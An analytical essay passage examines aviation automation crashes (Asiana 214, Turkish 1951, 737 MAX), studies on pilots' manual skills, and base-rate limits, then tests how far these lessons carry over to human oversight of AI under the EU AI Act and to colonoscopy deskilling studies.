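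Hart's statement is defensible, because reliance mattered more than its place in the findings suggests. According to Rosenkrans, the NTSB considered mistaken beliefs about the automation the primary reason the crew was slow to notice and correct the falling speed. But the second half of Hart's sentence is just as important as the first. Explaining the system better to a pilot who wrongly believes that the autothrottle always protects the speed is a much more specific remedy than telling him to be less trusting in general.

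The evidence of complacency is better for Asiana 214 than for Air France 447. Bramble estimated that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. Those are long gaps so close to the ground, although no one recorded where the pilots were looking. Bramble attributed them partly to a well-established effect: people check automated systems less as their manual workload rises. He also said that practice and training do little to eliminate this effect, which is a reason to doubt that more hand flying would.

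### An autothrottle that worked as designed

Roger Cox, who led the operational side of the investigation, wrote that the automation "worked exactly as designed". His *Automation exceptions and flight path management* explains that HOLD lets a pilot adjust the thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle. The 777 also has a "wake-up" feature that engages the autothrottle when the speed gets too low, but it does not work in HOLD. With the flaps set for this landing, it would otherwise have acted at 124 knots and brought the speed back to 137. The aircraft slowed through 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact, so the feature might well have saved it.

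Asiana argued that this logic was a design fault. According to AIN's *Asiana critical Boeing 777s autothrottle design* (2014), the airline's submission to the NTSB called the warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining airspeed "inadequate" and complained that the low-speed alert came too late for a crew on approach to recover. The airline conceded that its pilots had failed to maintain their speed and to go around.

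Regulators had raised the issue with Boeing before the crash. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle on a Boeing 787 let the speed fall. The two planes' autothrottles have essentially the same logic. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, expressed concern, and Boeing put clearer guidance in the 787's manuals. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt wrote that "nothing was done" for the 777. That may be too strong, since a simulator instructor told investigators that he had learned about the exception from a 2012 update to the 777's manual.

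Boeing rejected the finding that its system had contributed to the crash. *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014) reproduces the company's statement, which said that every system had performed as designed and that several models had made more than 55 million safe landings with the autoflight system. That record shows that accidents like this are rare, but not that pilots understand HOLD, because on nearly all of those landings nobody would have left the levers at idle in that mode and waited for the autothrottle to act.

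Investigators asked four Asiana instructor captains what the autothrottle would do in a sequence much like the one on Flight 214. Two correctly answered that it would go into HOLD, one answered incorrectly, and one did not know. A ground instructor had encountered the problem three times himself and considered it an "anomaly". He had warned his students about it, including the pilot flying Flight 214, but Asiana never put the warning in its manuals.

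Four captains are a small sample, but they trained other pilots to fly the 777. If half of them could not predict the system's behaviour, the misunderstanding was not peculiar to this crew. Sumwalt similarly told the hearing that he did not think this was "a case of crew competency", FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB's finding on complexity and documentation therefore seems better supported than Boeing's objection to it, even if the system worked as its designers intended.

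In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA for better training on the 777's autothrottle and a special review of how the aircraft controls its speed. It also wanted designers to develop low-speed alerts suited to each phase of flight. The 777's alert was designed for cruise, and on Flight 214 it sounded at about the last moment when a go-around could have worked.

### More practice, but of what?

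The NTSB thought that more chances to fly the 777 by hand in training would "most likely" have helped the pilot flying to use the trim better, notice the falling speed and add power. Trim takes the load off the control column at a given speed. If a pilot has trimmed a 777 and then holds the nose up as it slows, the column feels heavier. The pilot flying never trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot. According to Bramble, the pilot was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds at approach speed, so he was less likely to notice a few pounds more. His previous aircraft was the A320, which pilots do not trim by hand, so hand flying it would not have taught him the habit. This may be why he didn't trim the 777.

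Asiana discouraged hand flying. Its 777 chief pilot told investigators that the airline recommended as much automation as possible, and crews usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. In *Operational Factors*, its slides for the board meeting, the NTSB described the pilot flying as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana, the NTSB asked for more manual flight in training and normal service. It also asked the airline to tell crews to switch off both flight directors on a visual approach when not following them.

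More hand flying would not necessarily have prevented the high approach. The autopilot was on while the aircraft drifted above its path, and the crew lacked a sense of how high they were and how quickly they needed to descend. Bramble thought this mental skill can fade when pilots always have precise guidance. Cox pointed out that the aircraft's computer was displaying a suitable descent path, which the crew could have set the autopilot to follow. Using the automation better might therefore also have prevented the crash.

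### Experiments on manual flying

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand control and mental skills separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with full automation, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then without either aid. On other runs, they navigated without the flight management computer or dealt with faulty instruments after the experimenters had disabled the automatic warnings.

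The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with all the aids off. Their navigation was much worse, and only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they often failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

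The pilots usually noticed that an instrument was faulty but had more trouble diagnosing the problem. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose the first time it sounded, unlike the pilot flying on Air France 447, but half the group set it off four or more times.

During the missed approach, pilots who flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when both were off. From similar but statistically insignificant results on the arrival, Casner and colleagues suspected that the autothrottle causes problems when pilots use it without the autopilot, or that pilots don't fully understand it. The pilots of Flight 214 were using the autothrottle without the autopilot. These results suggest that pilots who want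 to practise controlling speed should move the thrust levers themselves.

The study also found that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. It can't show which caused which, or whether the pilots had been better before they relied on automation, because it tested them only once. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to pilots who never learned the basic skills well.

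*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach without a flight director and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice. This result is compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding on hand control, despite seeming to contradict it, because a pilot can become less precise and still land safely. *Flying the Needles* measured average deviation from the path, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally.

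A more recent review, Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), agreed that mental skills fade faster than hand control. Leonidov also counted 73 loss-of-control events between 2010 and 2024 and classed 41 as involving manual skill. But that class includes late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, which is a different problem from clumsy handling. His recommended practice intervals rely partly on a 30 percent decline in mental skills over four months, a figure he attributes to Casner and colleagues. They did not measure a decline over time, so the intervals have little support.

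Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade article on a survey whose results came out in 2025, describes manual flying skills as degrading even among experienced instructors. It attributes this to restrictive airline policies, overreliance on simulators and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. That fear could discourage hand flying even at airlines that officially allow it.

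### What regulators advise

Six months before the crash, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) had warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. The alert came after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low and to use automation when it was high. Workload became high during the approach to San Francisco, so the advice would have helped this crew mainly through practice on earlier flights.

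The FAA also changed its rules in 2013 to require more manual flying in airline training. Leonidov reports that another alert, in 2017, recommended letting pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as safety and operations allow, and he lists further guidance from 2022. He notes that current rules still don't require regular hand flying between annual checks, and that those checks often test how well pilots manage the automation rather than how well they fly without it.

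## How far do the crashes support general claims about human oversight?

A crash can show that people supervising a machine sometimes fail to prevent an accident, but not how often. Estimating that rate also requires counting the times they succeed. Investigators spend years on a crash, but a pilot who notices the speed dropping and pushes the thrust levers forward may never tell anyone. The BEA's comparison of Air France 447 with similar flights was unusual because it included some of the cases that ended safely.

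### What happens on ordinary flights

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is a study for the FAA by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including Woods and Sarter. The group complained that nearly all safety data describe things going wrong. Even when pilots prevent an accident, the investigators' report rarely explains what they did well.

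The group therefore combined several sources. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports from pilots and controllers. It also used totals from trained observers who sat in on 9,155 normal flights, and it interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. The accidents all happened after a similar FAA study in 1996, and their final reports had to be out by July 2009, so they include neither Air France 447 nor Asiana 214.

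| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Manual handling error | Over 60% |
| Crew coordination problems | Over 60% |
| Pilots "out of the control loop" | Over 50% |
| Reduced awareness of the situation | Over 50% |
| Mode selection error | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | About 25% |
| Equipment malfunction | 15% |

These figures support the popular account less than they seem to. The group chose accidents relevant to automated flight systems, and it warns that its percentages don't apply to accidents in general. It also coded what investigators had written without reanalysing the events, and some of its categories assume a cause. The full description of the "reduced awareness" category begins "Reliance on automation reduces pilots' awareness", so a reviewer who ticked it for a crew that had lost track of the aircraft was also attributing the lapse to reliance on automation.

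"Manual handling error" covers clumsy flying, but also mismanaging the autothrottle and failing to take control because nobody noticed that the autopilot had disconnected. Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in handling skills, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect it. The 27 percent figure for mode errors is also uncertain. It would mean seven accidents, but an appendix mentions only two such errors, perhaps because it lists kinds of error rather than cases.

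The normal flights are more informative, because they show that pilots intervene often and usually succeed. Observers recorded an equipment malfunction on 20 percent of them, which would be roughly 1,800 of the 9,155. The group treats major incidents as cases where the pilots contained the risk, and malfunctions were a factor in over half of those. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the computer.

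Most of those malfunctions were presumably minor, and many have a checklist. The group was more worried about faults with no procedure, or with one that only partly fits. Most of the famous crashes involved unfamiliar faults, and crews' success with familiar ones is weak evidence of how they will handle those.

Observers also saw many crews skip or shorten their cross-checks, which rarely affected the flight path. One airline called the habit a "lack of suspicion". These observations are decent evidence that reliable equipment makes people check less. They also show that crews miss checks on many safe flights, so a missed check found before a crash is not unusual in itself.

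### A base-rate example

A report that automation was in use in 23 of 26 accidents would be hard to interpret without a figure for how often it is in use on all flights. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites an FAA estimate of 90 percent of flight time. If automation had no effect on safety, and accidents were spread evenly over flight time, we would expect it to be in use in about 23 of the 26 accidents (0.9 × 26). Even 26 out of 26 would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 26). If the number were 13, hand flying would look nine times as dangerous per hour, since half of the accidents would fall in a tenth of the time.

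But accidents cluster near take-off and landing, where pilots also do most of their hand flying, and FAA rules generally prohibit using the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off. If pilots used automation for only half of the time in the phases where accidents happen, the expected number would be 13, and 23 would be alarming. A proper comparison needs the rate of automation use for each phase of flight. The Inspector General found that the FAA has no method for determining how often pilots fly by hand, so even the 90 percent figure is rough.

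It is also unclear when automation counts as "in use". On Air France 447, the autopilot had disconnected before the pilot raised the nose. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle was switched on but doing nothing. A researcher could classify either crash as happening with automation in use or without it.

Accident rates by aircraft generation avoid some of these problems because they include every flight. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, and the newest, whose computers limit what a pilot can command, has the lowest fatal accident rate. This makes it hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because newer aircraft differ in many other ways. The working group also credits more reliable engines, better simulators, crew training, collision avoidance and terrain warnings for the safety record. Airlines that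 buy new aircraft may also differ from those that fly old ones.

Even a reliable estimate of automation's overall effect on crashes would not show how well pilots oversee it. Automation could prevent ten crashes for every one it helps to cause, and pilots could still be worse at taking over than they used to be.

### Turkish Airlines 1951 and the 737 MAX

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed on approach to Amsterdam, killing nine people. One of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, had read minus eight feet. The autothrottle relied on that altimeter, so it cut the thrust to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The crew had joined the descent path from above and needed low thrust to get down to it, so idle looked normal at first. The three pilots in the cockpit reacted only when the stall warning sounded at about 460 feet.

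Turkish Airlines 1951 is the closest match to Asiana 214. In both cases the autothrottle stopped maintaining airspeed during a rushed approach, and nobody acted in time on the airspeed display, which was correct. Two similar crashes are better evidence of a pattern than one. But Dutch investigators found that the fault in the Turkish aircraft had also occurred on two of its recent landings, both of which ended safely. Hardly anyone would have heard of those landings if the crash had not led investigators to the data.

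The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a different kind of failure. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, so he had no reason to know about it. The Ethiopian crew knew about it and cut power to the motor that moves the tail. At their speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

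These pilots noticed the problem and tried to intervene. More monitoring would have helped only slightly, for instance in catching the Ethiopian aircraft's high speed. Vanderburgh's advice to step down to hand flying would not have been enough either, because MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off. The main problem in these crashes was that the designers had given too much authority to one unreliable input.

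The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabilizer trim motor and reached Jakarta. Pilots could therefore override the system, but that flight doesn't show that the design was acceptable.

### How writers on AI use aviation

Tim Harford's 2016 Guardian essay "Crash" moves from Air France 447 to driverless cars and argues that automation leaves people out of practice for the hardest moments. More recent writers often draw this lesson without discussing the accident. The December 2025 rud.is blog post *Are We Becoming Children of the MagentAI?* applies Vanderburgh's phrase to software developers who use AI. It says that pilots in 1997 "were forgetting how to actually fly the damn plane", and that technology workers now risk the same.

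That is the popular version of the lecture, but the lecture itself was mostly about choosing the right level of automation. The post cites a fall of almost 20 percent in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, which would mean fewer people acquire the skill, and a study in which developers using AI tools took 19 percent longer while believing they were faster. Neither is an example of experts losing their skills. The worry about young developers does resemble one part of Air France 447, where the airline had never taught its pilots to handle the aircraft at high altitude.

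Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) use aviation more carefully in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They call automation bias an old phenomenon that is "well documented in other settings such as aviation", and ask what follows from putting it into law.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended in 2026, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, override its output, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. This definition is broader than following a wrong cue and would also cover complacency.

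None of these rules applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and asylum. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

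The crashes support some parts of Article 14 of the EU AI Act better than others. The Asiana 214 crash supports teaching overseers a system's limits more than it supports making them aware of automation bias, because the pilot flying had misunderstood the autothrottle. The Cali crash investigators had already concluded that general warnings were not enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". This doesn't carry over well to aviation, because an aircraft in the air has no such state. On Air France 447, the emergency began when the automation stopped. Stopping is usually safe, if inconvenient, for a system that screens job applications, but it might not be for one that is halfway through changing a hospital's records.

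Laux and Ruschemeier also see a difficulty in how the Act assigns responsibility. The AI's provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and working conditions, which also cause it. A provider could formally comply by adding a notice. Aviation has the same split between manufacturer and airline, but the NTSB was free to criticise both Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

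### Testing the analogy

How far the accidents support claims about AI oversight depends on the overseer's job. One such job is that of a bank employee who approves or rejects loans on an AI system's recommendation.

Pilots hold licences, qualify on each type of aircraft and go back to the simulator regularly. The bank employee needs no licence, and the Act requires only that the bank choose someone with the necessary competence, so oversight is likely to be harder for the employee in this respect. The difference in training may be smaller for monitoring itself, since the Inspector General found that only 5 of 19 initial simulator training plans at US airlines specifically mentioned it.

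The pilots of Air France 447 had less than a minute to prevent a stall, while a bank employee can leave a loan application for hours. Startle, which matters so much in the BEA's account of the crash, therefore hardly affects the employee. But a person overseeing an AI agent has less time than the pilots did if the agent takes hundreds of actions before anyone reads the first.

A pilot who doubts the autothrottle can check the airspeed, which comes from a separate instrument. A bank employee who doubts an AI's assessment of an applicant can read the applicant's file, but the file may contain the same errors that led to the AI's mistake, and reading it properly takes up the time the AI was meant to save. Independent checking is therefore harder in most AI oversight, unless the organisation pays for a second source of information.

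The volume of recommendations also makes oversight harder. A flight crew supervises one aircraft, while the employee may see two hundred recommendations a day, nearly all of them fine. But volume also makes performance much easier to measure. The bank can slip applications with known errors into the queue and count how many the employee catches, which would give it a measure of complacency. No airline could do this with passengers on board, and accident investigators have to guess how complacent a crew was.

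Bank employees who decide on loans get worse feedback than pilots do. An aircraft that is too slow starts to sink and shake, so the crew soon learns that something is wrong. But if a bank turns down a good borrower, that person goes away and nobody finds out that the loan would have been repaid. An employee could make this mistake for years while growing more confident.

Aviation and other kinds of oversight may differ most in how easily the output can be judged. Everyone agreed that Asiana 214 should have been flying at 137 knots. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the correct outcome of many oversight decisions is difficult or impossible to identify, which also makes it difficult to prove that the overseer was biased. This makes oversight harder for loans, hiring or asylum claims, and harder still where the system draws on knowledge its overseer lacks. Oversight is easier where a computer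 can check the result, as with software that has good tests.

The accidents are a reasonable source of hypotheses about AI oversight, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. They are a handful of failures among an enormous number of flights, and some depended on the pilots having only seconds to act. These limits also weaken the argument that if trained pilots with good instruments fail, everyone else will do worse, although the differences in training, feedback and checking give it some support.

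### Doctors with and without AI

Studies of people who work with AI are more useful for answering this question than further crashes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The clinics then turned the tool on or off depending on the date of the examination. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

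The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower.

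This looks like what the aviation argument predicts, and in very experienced people. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the before-and-after comparison was not randomised and covered short periods in one country, and that the season or the mix of patients could explain the result. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients. The clinics also seem to have become much busier. The study includes 795 procedures from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

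The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not statistically significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. A lower detection rate could reflect either lost skill or lost attention. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill after decades of practice. I think it's more likely that doctors who had got used to the tool's on-screen markers searched less carefully without them, which would be closer to complacency.

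A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The measure this time was the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 percent before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after its removal. After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors' results before and after AI were practically the same.

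The Norwegian study is larger and was planned in advance, so it should lower confidence in the Polish result, but it doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with odds of detection anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher after AI. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, including one who did only 14. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without the tool, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. And the Norwegian tool made no significant difference to the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have had much reason to depend on it.
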